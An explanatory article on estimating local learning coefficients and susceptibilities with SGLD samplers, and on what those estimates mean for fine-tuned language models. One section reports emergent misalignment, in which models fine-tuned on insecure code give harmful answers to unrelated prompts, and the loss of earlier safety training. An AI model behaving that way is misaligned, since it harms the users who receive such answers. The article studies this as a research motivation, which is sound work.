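# Learning-coefficient and susceptibility estimates in language model fine-tuning

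## What do these two estimates measure, and why apply them to fine-tuning?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics, due mainly to Sumio Watanabe, for models such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings make the same predictions. The theory offers two measurements of a trained network. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a solution the network has reached, and susceptibilities measure how parts of the network respond to small changes in the data. Researchers developed both on networks they had trained from scratch, most of them small. Most language models that people use have instead been fine-tuned, meaning that a developer took a network already trained on an enormous body of text and trained it a little further on a narrower set of examples. The meaning of the two measurements after fine-tuning is much less settled.

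### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights, the adjustable numbers in its matrices, determine those probabilities, and large models have billions of them. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large collection of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, in which case the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment of training.

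Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss and changes the data. The developer supplies prompts with example responses and usually computes the loss only on the response tokens.

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) writes the adapted weight matrix as W = W_pre + BA. Training leaves the pretrained matrix W_pre fixed and changes only B, which has r columns, and A, which has r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 32, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 262,000. An adapter restricts which weights can change but does not determine the training goal, and developers use adapters with both supervised and preference data.

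Preference fine-tuning starts from judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. A common method is to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, using the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. This sets the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one to σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it. A preference loss therefore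 leaves some freedom in the network that a next-token loss does not.

### How the learning coefficient counts directions

One can picture the loss as a surface, with its height at each setting of the weights equal to the loss there. Training ends at a low point on this surface, where some changes to the weights raise the loss steeply and others hardly at all. The learning coefficient summarises how much room there is to change the weights without raising the loss much.

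Fix a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the loss at the minimum by less than ε. A smaller tolerance leaves a smaller volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, λ, as the exponent in the law that V(ε) follows as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

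If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the permitted settings run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Cutting ε by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, shrinks the interval tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, it is much flatter near its minimum. The interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, and the same cut shrinks it only about 3.2-fold, from 0.63 to 0.2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the exponent, because the tolerance does not constrain it.

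In a regular model, the kind that classical statistics assumes, the best setting is a single point and the loss rises quadratically in all d directions around it. The permitted region is then an ellipsoid whose radius scales as √ε and whose volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, half the parameter count. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes λ more generally as a weighted count of constrained directions, in which a direction counts as 1/2 if the loss rises as u² along it, 1/4 if it rises as u⁴, and 0 if the direction is unused. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ with a third, unused weight therefore has λ = 3/4, whereas a regular model with three parameters has λ = 3/2.

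Real directions do not always separate so neatly. Some two-weight examples from Lau and colleagues, Ji and colleagues and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, show what can happen:

| Loss near the minimum | Weights | λ | Shrinkage of V when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 10 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | about 3.2 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 1/2 | 10 |
| a²b² | 2 | 1/2, with m = 2 | about 5.9 from ε = 0.01, nearing 10 for tiny ε |
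| a²b⁴ | 2 | 1/4 | nearing 3.2 for tiny ε |
| w₁² + … + w_d² | d | d/2 | 10^d |

With (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the two weights act as one. With a²b², the loss is zero along both axes, and the point where they cross adds a logarithmic factor to the volume. The effect of this factor fades so slowly that at ε = 0.01 the volume still behaves as though the exponent were well below 1/2. λ describes the limit as ε approaches zero, so measurements, which are always made at a finite tolerance, can differ from it.

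Degeneracy refers to directions or curves along which the loss hardly changes, and more of it means a lower λ. Networks have many such directions. Levine gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, where the matching row of the preceding matrix can take any values because its output is multiplied by zero. In an adapter, doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged. Curvature (the second derivatives of the loss) cannot fully capture degeneracy. For example, the loss w⁴ and a weight that has no effect on the loss both have zero curvature at the minimum, but they contribute 1/4 and 0 to λ.

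Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error, already small, is halved. A low-λ solution is simpler in the sense that its weights can be specified less precisely.

In a singular model, λ also depends on the data distribution. The same weights can have different learning coefficients on general web text and on medical questions, which matters in fine-tuning because the training data change. The definition also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, which may not be true of a checkpoint from the middle of a run. Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for billions of weights, so practitioners estimate λ with a sampler that randomly perturbs the weights around the checkpoint and records how much the loss rises.

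### What the free-energy formula trades off

The learning coefficient earns the name "complexity" through a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts from a prior, a spread of plausibility over all settings, and reweights it by how well each setting predicts the data. The result is the posterior. The free energy F of a region of weight space is the negative logarithm of the total weight that the region receives before normalisation, so the posterior favours regions with low free energy. For a region around a good solution and n training examples, the leading terms are

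F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss per example. The second term comes straight from the volume law. With n examples, the data can tell apart loss differences of about 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n gives a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. In a regular model this becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the classical Bayesian information criterion.

The formula trades fit against complexity, and fit counts for more as the amount of data grows. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B and a learning coefficient 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, A's penalty for fit is 10 higher than B's and its penalty for complexity is about 69 lower, so the posterior favours A. With 100,000 examples, the differences are 1,000 and about 115, so the posterior strongly favours B. Ignoring the smaller terms of the formula, the two differences are equal at a little above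 9,000 examples, and almost all of the posterior moves from A to B as the dataset grows by about a thousand examples around that point. In the theory, abrupt changes like this are called phase transitions.

If the two losses are equal, the posterior gives more weight to the solution with the lower LLC, λ. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as internal model selection. Ferry and colleagues recall that, on new data from the same source, the expected error of the Bayesian learner's averaged prediction is λ/n to leading order. Of two models that can both represent the truth, the one with the smaller λ therefore predicts better.

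### The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient training

All of this is exact for Bayesian learning, but developers train language models by running SGD or a related method from one starting point. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that the weights where training stops need not be the ones that rank highest under the posterior. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, says there is little reason a priori to expect such methods to prefer degenerate solutions.

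There is some evidence that the learning coefficient is relevant to SGD training. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. Larsson studied an idealised form of training in theory: gradient descent with a tiny learning rate and equal random noise in every direction, starting from weights that already minimise the loss. His analysis suggests that the weights then drift along the set of minima towards its more degenerate parts, and that the pull towards these parts grows without limit as the weights approach them. He does not prove that the process converges to the limit he describes, and the noise in real SGD is not equal in every direction. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) proposes that SGD settles into the Bayesian posterior after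 a correction for how accessible each region is, and that the learning coefficient determines this accessibility.

The transfer from Bayesian learning to gradient training remains a hypothesis. The LLC describes the shape of the loss surface at a minimum, however training reached it. The hypothesis is needed to claim that training reached a solution because its λ was low, or that low λ predicts how well an SGD-trained network will generalise. Such claims are harder to support for fine-tuning, because a run of a few dozen steps from a fixed pretrained checkpoint has little opportunity to search for the simplest solution. Levine warns that even in the Bayesian case, nothing guarantees that the simplest solution implements the intended behaviour. It may be a shortcut that happens to match that behaviour on the training data.

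### Susceptibilities

A learning coefficient is one number for a whole network or a chosen part of it, so it cannot show which data a part has specialised in. Susceptibilities, an idea from physics, can show this. Physicists learn about the inside of a magnet by applying a weak field and measuring how the magnetisation responds. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) defines a network's susceptibility as the first-order response of a measured quantity to a small shift in the data distribution, such as towards more computer code. If the quantity is attached to one component, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), the susceptibility measures how strongly that component is tied to code. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) computes this number for each of the 16 heads of a 3-million-parameter model, for each token in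 its context. *Structural Inference* (2025) reports that patterns in these numbers pick out the induction circuit, the group of heads that continues a sequence seen earlier in the text. Both results come from small models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies the method to a much larger, fine-tuned network, a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and measures benchmark losses instead of component-level quantities.

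### Why fine-tuning is an attractive target

Fine-tuning runs are short, and they can change a model's behaviour far outside the training task. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with rank-32 adapters on 5,400 code examples for 43 steps each. They used 240 open-ended prompts to compare checkpoints from each run with a matching model trained on secure code. In one run of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3.1, the two stayed close until step 8, when the model had acquired 93% of the coding skill, and then its alignment fell sharply. Across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, an average of 93% of the task learning came before it.

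That pattern makes measuring internal change appealing, because the change that matters most to the developer has yet to happen when the usual measure shows the run nearly finished. However, only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their runs. The 93% refers to skill at the task, not to the loss, and the "safe" checkpoint is only the last one without a statistically significant difference.

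Other evidence points the opposite way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared training loss with behaviour across several models and datasets and found that misalignment mostly grew along a logarithmic curve as the loss fell. Among runs with different learning-rate schedules on one dataset, none behaved markedly better at an equal or lower loss. If that holds generally, the loss already provides much of the information about behaviour, and an LLC estimate has less to add. The two findings are partly compatible. On a logarithmic curve, each halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, so a late drop that is barely visible on a plot can accompany a large change in behaviour. The paper also reports runs in which the loss dropped fast and then levelled off.

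A developer could not learn what changed inside the model from a correlation with the loss, even a perfect one. The model may have acquired a new general disposition, or fine-tuning may have overwritten earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues discuss the second possibility as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier learning during new training. The loss curve looks the same in both cases, although they call for different remedies.

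A 43-step fine-tuning run is short enough to keep every checkpoint easily, and the pretrained model is always available as a baseline. But each sampler draw takes about as much computation as a training step, so a single LLC estimate with a few hundred draws can take more computation than the fine-tuning did. The estimate is worth computing only if it adds information beyond the loss curve and the ordinary behavioural tests.

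Applying these estimates to fine-tuning raises three questions. Does fine-tuning make a model more complex, because it adds a skill, or less complex, because it narrows what the model does? How do adapters affect the measurement, given that they change which weights are trained and add their own degeneracy? And do the estimates detect changes inside the model that don't show up in the loss?

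## How is a learning coefficient estimated, and how accurate are the estimates?

The usual estimator of the LLC, from Lau and colleagues, rescales the average rise in loss when a sampler perturbs the weights around a checkpoint:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

Here w* is the checkpoint and L_n(w) is the average loss of the weights w on n examples. E denotes an average over the local posterior, a probability distribution over weights near the checkpoint with density proportional to

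exp( −nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

The first term in the exponent favours weights with low loss, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. Only the product nβ matters for the calculation, so researchers often report it. The second term penalises distance from the checkpoint, and the localisation strength γ sets how heavily. The hat on λ̂ distinguishes the sampler's estimate from the theoretical λ.

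### Why the average rise in loss gives λ

If K is the rise in loss above the minimum and the multiplicity m is 1, the volume law implies that the amount of weight space with a rise close to K is proportional to K^(λ−1). If we ignore γ, the local posterior multiplies this amount by e^(−nβK), which gives less weight to higher losses. K then follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)². Multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. For the loss w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ) and the estimator returns 1/2. For w⁴, it returns 1/4.

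The distance penalty distorts this result. Suppose the loss along some direction is hw²/2, where h is the curvature. With the penalty, that direction contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

instead of ½. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is well above γ/nβ, and hardly at all if its curvature is well below. The settings therefore help to determine which directions the estimate includes.

Theory recommends setting β proportional to 1/log n, because Watanabe proved that the estimator is then unbiased in the limit of many examples. However, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) acknowledge in *From Global to Local* that the theorem assumes a bounded region of weights, and a distance penalty does not impose a hard boundary.

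### Sampling step by step

Nobody can calculate the average over the local posterior exactly for a large network. The standard sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), resembles ordinary training with added noise. From the current weights w_t it computes

w_(t+1) = w_t − (ε/2) · [ nβ · g_t + γ(w_t − w*) ] + √ε · η_t

where ε is the step size, g_t is the gradient of the loss on a random minibatch of examples, and η_t is a fresh draw of standard normal noise for every weight. An estimate then goes as follows:

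1. Start at the checkpoint and record its loss.
2. Draw a minibatch and move the weights in the direction that lowers its loss.
3. Pull the weights back towards the checkpoint, more strongly the further they have moved.
4. Add the noise. Without it, the weights would settle near a minimum instead of exploring the region around it.
5. Record the loss and return to step 2, for hundreds or thousands of rounds.
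6. Discard the early draws, because the weights are still close to the start and their loss is too low. Average the rest and apply the formula.
7. Repeat with several independent chains and average the results. The spread between chains gives an idea of the sampling error.

In code, steps 2 to 4 form a single update. The settings vary widely between studies. Hitchcock and Hoogland worked with deep linear networks, which are simplified networks whose learning coefficients are known. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, worked with open language models from the Pythia family with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

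| Setting | Deep linear networks | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per chain | 50,000, discarding the first 90% | 200, or 100 from 1 billion parameters up |
| Chains | 1 | 4 |
| Minibatch | 500 examples | 32 texts of 2,048 tokens |
| nβ | about 72,000 | 30 |
| γ | 1 | 300 |
| γ/nβ | about 0.000014 | 10 |

The first column follows the theoretical choice β = 1/log n, with a million examples. Urdshals and colleagues report that they could not get stable estimates for their models with this choice. The last row shows the effect of the change. A direction with a curvature of 1 contributes about 0.045 to the estimate under the Pythia settings, but almost exactly 0.5 under the first column's settings. Evidence that the estimator is accurate under the first column's settings therefore doesn't automatically apply to the Pythia settings.

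The language-model estimates are also expensive. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end data-centre GPU.

No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples the local posterior of a neural network correctly, so the case for using it is empirical. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, typically linear growth. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly. Far from the minimum, a single step can overshoot to a point where the loss is even steeper, and the chain diverges.

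### Tests against known answers

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinear operation between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the deep network's loss surface is much more complicated because many combinations of matrices have the same product. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks. For example, for two 100 by 100 matrices whose product must equal a target matrix of rank 50, the formula gives λ = 4,687.5, whereas a regular model with the same 20,000 weights would have λ = 10,000.

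In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) randomly generated many such networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and compared the SGLD estimates with the formula. The estimates were close to the theoretical values across several orders of magnitude, including when SGD had to find the minimum first. They also compared SGLD, on a small nonlinear network, with an older sampler that computes the gradient on the whole dataset at every step. The two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones.

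Furman and Lau also tested whether the estimate stays the same when weights are rescaled in a way that changes neither the network's output nor the true λ. In a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), dividing one layer's weights and biases by a constant and multiplying the next layer's weights by it has this property. The estimate stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, but only with a separate step size for each layer, which they set by hand using the known constant. In an ordinary network nobody knows the right step sizes in advance, so the sampler has to adjust them as it runs.

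Furman and Lau acknowledge a weakness in the deep linear comparison: Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the best settings of the weights, and the setting under test may have a larger one. In the two-matrix example, if one matrix has full rank, it determines the other, and the LLC at that point is 5,000. A perfect estimate would then be about 7% higher than the formula's value and would wrongly be counted as an error.

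Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing weights whose exact LLC they could calculate. They tested five samplers at the most degenerate points of networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and at more typical points of networks with up to about 10,000 parameters. They plot the relative errors, (λ − λ̂)/λ, but don't give a single summary percentage. Each sampler appeared able to reach an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero.

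The errors also depended on how degenerate the point was. In the small networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical points and underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The variant with RMSProp scaling, described below, overestimated λ at typical points and was closer to the truth at the most degenerate ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. Both biases exaggerate the difference in λ between a simple solution and a complex one, though an estimator could still rank the two correctly.

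Deep linear networks are also an incomplete test. Their learning coefficients always equal half the number of locally constrained directions, so they never have a minimum as flat as that of w⁴. Nobody knows the true learning coefficients of large nonlinear networks.

### How RMSProp scaling helps

Plain SGLD uses one step size, ε, for every weight. For the chain to stay stable, ε must be less than 4/(nβh + γ), where h is the curvature in the steepest direction. A direction with a ten-thousandth of that curvature then needs up to ten thousand times as many steps to explore its range. If the chain ends too soon, the flatter directions contribute too little and λ̂ is too low.

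RMSProp scaling gives each weight i its own step size. The sampler keeps a running average v_i of the squared gradient for that weight and uses the step size

ε_i = ε / (√v_i + a)

where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with gradients a hundred times larger takes steps about a hundred times smaller. The sampler scales the gradient step and the pull towards the checkpoint by ε_i and the noise by √ε_i, which keeps the right balance between them as long as v_i changes slowly. Steep and flat directions then move at more similar rates, so a wider range of values for ε works. In the benchmark, RMSProp scaling and a related method based on the Adam optimiser gave accurate results over the widest ranges of step sizes in networks of 1 million and 10 million parameters. The advantage narrowed at 100 million and was less clear at 100,000.

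When the step size is too large, the RMSProp variant fails visibly. The recorded losses spike, and the estimate either exceeds d/2, the theoretical maximum, by orders of magnitude or becomes NaN. The Adam variant deteriorates gradually while its losses still look normal, and plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong value. A likely reason, which the benchmark does not test, is that scaling brings many directions to the limit of stability at about the same step size. In plain SGLD, only the few steepest directions reach it first. They inflate the estimate while poorly explored flat directions lower it, and the two errors can partly cancel.

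Hitchcock and Hoogland repeated the comparison on a small language model with four layers of attention heads, estimating the LLC of individual heads during training. The RMSProp variant gave consistent curves across step sizes, but plain SGLD did not. The true LLCs are unknown, so this result does not show whether the RMSProp estimates are accurate.

### What other temperatures can add

The standard estimator samples at one temperature. Write T for 1/(nβ) and M(T) for the average loss of the sampled weights. If the volume law held exactly, M(T) would be a straight line, L_n(w*) + λT, and there would be several equivalent ways to find its slope. Ferry and colleagues review these alternatives and in October 2026 proposed a new one. In terms of T they are:

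| Estimator | Formula | Temperatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in loss | λ̂ = [M(T) − L_n(w*)] / T | 1 |
| Posterior variance (heat capacity) | λ̂ = Var[L_n(w)] / T² | 1 |
| Two temperatures | λ̂ = [M(T₁) − M(T₂)] / (T₁ − T₂) | 2 |
| Linear fit | slope b of M(T) ≈ a + bT | several |
| Curvature-corrected fit | slope b + 2cT of M(T) ≈ a + bT + cT², fitted locally | several |

The name "heat capacity" comes from physics, where it means how fast a material's energy rises with its temperature. Var[L_n(w)]/T² is exactly the slope of M at temperature T, so one chain at a single temperature is enough to estimate that slope. This estimate also doesn't use the checkpoint's own loss, which helps if that loss is noisy or the checkpoint is not a minimum. But a variance is harder to estimate than an average, and if the sampler records losses on random minibatches, differences between the minibatches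 inflate it.

In a real network, M(T) is usually curved, so λ̂ depends on the temperature. A sampler at temperature T explores losses roughly λT above the minimum, where the surface may have a different shape than in the zero-tolerance limit that defines λ. For example, if a model has a single weight w and loss w⁴ + 0.01w², the quadratic term dominates very close to zero, so the true λ is 1/2. Further out, the loss looks like w⁴, which has λ = 1/4. Even a perfect sampler with no distance penalty would return about 0.26 at nβ = 30 and about 0.44 at nβ = 72,000. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that temperature controls the resolution at which the sampler probes the loss surface, and say that the effect of temperature on the estimates is not yet fully understood.

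Theory ties β to 1/log n, so a larger dataset allows a larger nβ and finer resolution. At any finite n, some detail is still too small to detect.

Using several temperatures helps only if they cover the bend. In the example, points at temperatures around nβ = 30 would lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 1/4, so the quality of a linear fit would not reveal that the true value is 1/2. Ferry and colleagues note that estimates based on several temperatures are sensitive to the choice of temperatures, especially for deep models. Their correction reduces this sensitivity by adding the quadratic term, which lets the slope change with temperature, but it cannot recover structure that none of the chosen temperatures resolves. Using several temperatures also multiplies the computing time. At 3.5 hours per estimate, five temperatures would take 17.5 hours for one checkpoint of the largest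 Pythia model that Urdshals and colleagues sampled.

### The compressibility check on Pythia

Without true values for language models, Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent quantity that should follow λ. They chose compressibility. In the theory of minimum description length, a sender transmits a dataset by first sending a model and then sending the data in a code based on that model. They proved that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by

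λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. By a less formal argument, they derived the number of bits per weight needed to keep the rise in loss below ε, to leading order:

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

They tested the idea on Pythia checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. The main form of compression was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of quantisation intervals that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 per token, and compared it with λ̂. The relationship was nearly linear over a large range of checkpoints in each model, with R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit). Checkpoints with higher estimates were less compressible, as the theory predicts.

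The R² values somewhat overstate the strength of the relationship. The fits leave out checkpoints beyond the linear range, and the analysis excludes the last part of training because the original runs appeared unstable. λ̂ and compressibility also both tend to rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues show that plotting compressibility against the training step gives curves of a similar shape, so a high correlation doesn't prove that λ̂ adds much information beyond how long the model has trained.

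Results for other forms of compression were more mixed. Compressibility by low-rank approximation of selected weight matrices mostly fell as λ̂ rose, but it levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Random noise proportional to each weight did more damage at higher λ̂, as expected. Noise of a fixed size showed no simple pattern, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare.

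The absolute values are not the true learning coefficients. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and call such values unrealistic. The formula for b also suggests that the values are wrong. According to the formula, raising λ by 100 in a model with 14 million parameters should change the requirement by less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per weight, far too little to produce the differences they measured.

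The settings may explain much of this. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights have an average loss per token about 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's, so sampling has badly damaged the model rather than slightly perturbed it. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. Unless the sampled weights do worse than that, λ̂ cannot exceed about 325, however many parameters the model has.

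### Which comparisons are defensible

The best-supported use of the estimates is to order checkpoints from one training run, keeping the dataset, sampler, step size, number of steps, nβ and γ the same. Urdshals and colleagues make only this kind of comparison, hypothesizing that the effect of temperature does not distort differences between training steps. Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often each sampler ranked two deep linear networks correctly. The RMSProp and Adam variants ranked them reliably over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, including step sizes too small to give accurate values.

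However, that ranking test is easier than ordering two neighbouring checkpoints. The networks had random widths and depths, so many pairs had very different learning coefficients, whereas a short fine-tuning run may change λ only slightly. A claimed rise or fall should be larger than the spread between chains, and the ordering should stay the same when the temperature changes. For example, a solution with the loss |w|³ has λ = 1/3. It looks more complex than the solution with the loss w⁴ + 0.01w² at nβ = 30 (0.33 against 0.26) but simpler at nβ = 72,000 (0.33 against 0.44).

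The direction of a change in the estimate is more trustworthy than its size, and one set of estimates is not enough to support a statement such as "complexity doubled". Absolute values from different settings are not comparable. Present methods also do not justify comparing models of different sizes or architectures, even when nβ and γ match. Urdshals and colleagues had to reduce the step size from 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.000003 for the largest, and they used half as many steps for the larger models, so a difference between two sizes could come from the sampler.

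## What changes when the checkpoint comes from a fine-tuning run?

Fine-tuning changes the loss, which undermines the assumption that the checkpoint is a local minimum of it. On the new data, the loss usually has a nonzero gradient at the pretrained (base) weights. If the gradient were zero there, gradient descent would not move them.

### How a slope distorts the estimate

If the checkpoint is on a slope, the sampler's gradient steps move the weights downhill, and their average loss can fall below the checkpoint's. The estimate λ̂ is then negative, although a true learning coefficient never is. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which applies the estimator to networks trained to satisfy physical equations, concludes that a negative estimate means the checkpoint is not a minimum. Lau and colleagues give another possible cause: a chain that starts at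 a local minimum can leave it for a region of lower loss.

A one-dimensional illustration shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that moving a single weight by u changes the loss by gu + hu²/2, where g is the slope at the checkpoint and h is the curvature. This loss is a parabola, so λ = 1/2 at its minimum. The local posterior is a bell curve with its centre at u = −nβg/(nβh + γ), and the estimator returns

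λ̂ = ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) − (nβg)² · (nβh + 2γ) / [2(nβh + γ)²]

The first term is what a minimum with this curvature would contribute, and the second is a deduction for the slope. With the Pythia settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, and a curvature of h = 10, the estimate at zero slope is λ̂ = 0.25, which is half the true value because of the localisation penalty. With a slope of g = 2, the deduction is 4.5 and λ̂ = −4.25.

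| Slope g | Distance from the minimum | λ̂ | True λ at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −4.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.88 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All four rows describe the same parabola. If training moved the weight from the first position to the last, λ̂ would rise by 4.5 even though the loss surface had not changed. A rising λ̂ early in a fine-tuning run may therefore mean only that the slope at the current weights is approaching zero.

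A negative value is at least a warning sign, but in a network, thousands of other directions add positive contributions that can hide the deduction. If they added 100 in this example, the total would rise from 95.75 to 100.25, which looks like a small, believable increase in complexity.

The problem is worse at finer resolution. With the deep-linear-network settings (γ = 1 and nβ = 72,000), the same slope of 2 would give an estimate of about −14,400.

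Stronger localisation reduces the slide downhill, but it also shrinks the estimate at the minimum. Raising γ from 300 to 30,000 in the example brings the estimate at g = 2 up to −0.11 but cuts the one at the minimum from 0.25 to 0.005, which leaves little to measure. Smaller steps or shorter chains also reduce the slide, but the sampler may then explore too little. Lau and colleagues warn that a large γ can overwhelm the gradient and make the sampler insensitive to the loss surface. They recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and lowering the step size while lengthening the chain. That advice comes mostly from deep linear networks, though, and language-model studies with nβ near 30 have used γ in the hundreds.

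Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining are not minima either, yet the estimator seems to work on them. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, obtained stable estimates throughout the training of small transformers as long as the localisation was strong enough. When it was too weak, the sampling chains escaped to solutions with lower loss. The researchers call the success surprising and suggest that the estimator may effectively measure a different loss, one for which the current weights are at a critical point.

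*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) develops this idea without fully settling it. Under some technical assumptions, LLC estimation cannot distinguish the full loss from a loss that leaves out the finer patterns in the data, and a lower β leaves out more of them. A half-trained model could therefore be near a minimum of the loss on the patterns it has already learned. This is less reassuring for base weights on fine-tuning data, which often contain patterns the model has yet to learn. An estimate can also be very stable but inaccurate, as the estimate of −0.11 at γ = 30,000 in the example would be.

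### Which data should the loss use?

In pretraining, the natural choice of data is more text from the same source. A fine-tuning run offers at least three choices, and each suits a different question. The last two columns below are expectations based on how the weights were trained, not measurements.

| Data | What the estimate describes | Base weights | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | How tightly general text prediction constrains the weights | Roughly near a minimum | On a slope that leads back towards the base weights |
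| Fine-tuning set | How tightly the new task constrains the weights | On a slope | Near a minimum if the run converged |
| Separate behavioural set, such as harmful requests paired with refusals | How tightly the tested behaviour constrains the weights | No reason to expect a minimum | No reason to expect a minimum, unless the training data cover the behaviour |

The first row includes "roughly" because developers often stop pretraining while the loss is still falling. A starting model that has already been instruction-tuned may be some distance from a minimum on pretraining text. The second row includes "if the run converged" because a run of a few dozen steps may stop well short of convergence.

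The first two choices can produce opposite trends from the same run. As training proceeds, the slope on the fine-tuning set shrinks, which raises λ̂. The slope on pretraining text grows as the weights leave the old minimum, which lowers λ̂. If both losses were parabolas like the one above, with their minima 0.2 apart, the fine-tuning estimate would rise from −4.25 to 0.25 and the pretraining estimate would fall from 0.25 to −4.25. A reader could conclude from the first that fine-tuning makes the model more complex, and from the second that it makes the model simpler, even though neither learning coefficient would have changed.

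An estimate on the fine-tuning set can use either training or held-out examples. Lau and colleagues reused their training data and saw no harm from it. Reuse is harder to justify when a fine-tuning run passes many times over a few thousand examples, because the weights may reach a minimum of the training loss while the held-out loss still has a slope or has begun to rise. Held-out examples are better for a claim about the task in general, and comparing the two estimates would show how much the result depends on memorised examples.

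A behavioural set needs target responses because the loss is computed against them. One way to avoid the slope is to use another model's predictions as the target. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) did this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, with a simpler transformer as the reference. Their loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reference's next-token probabilities are from those of the model under study.

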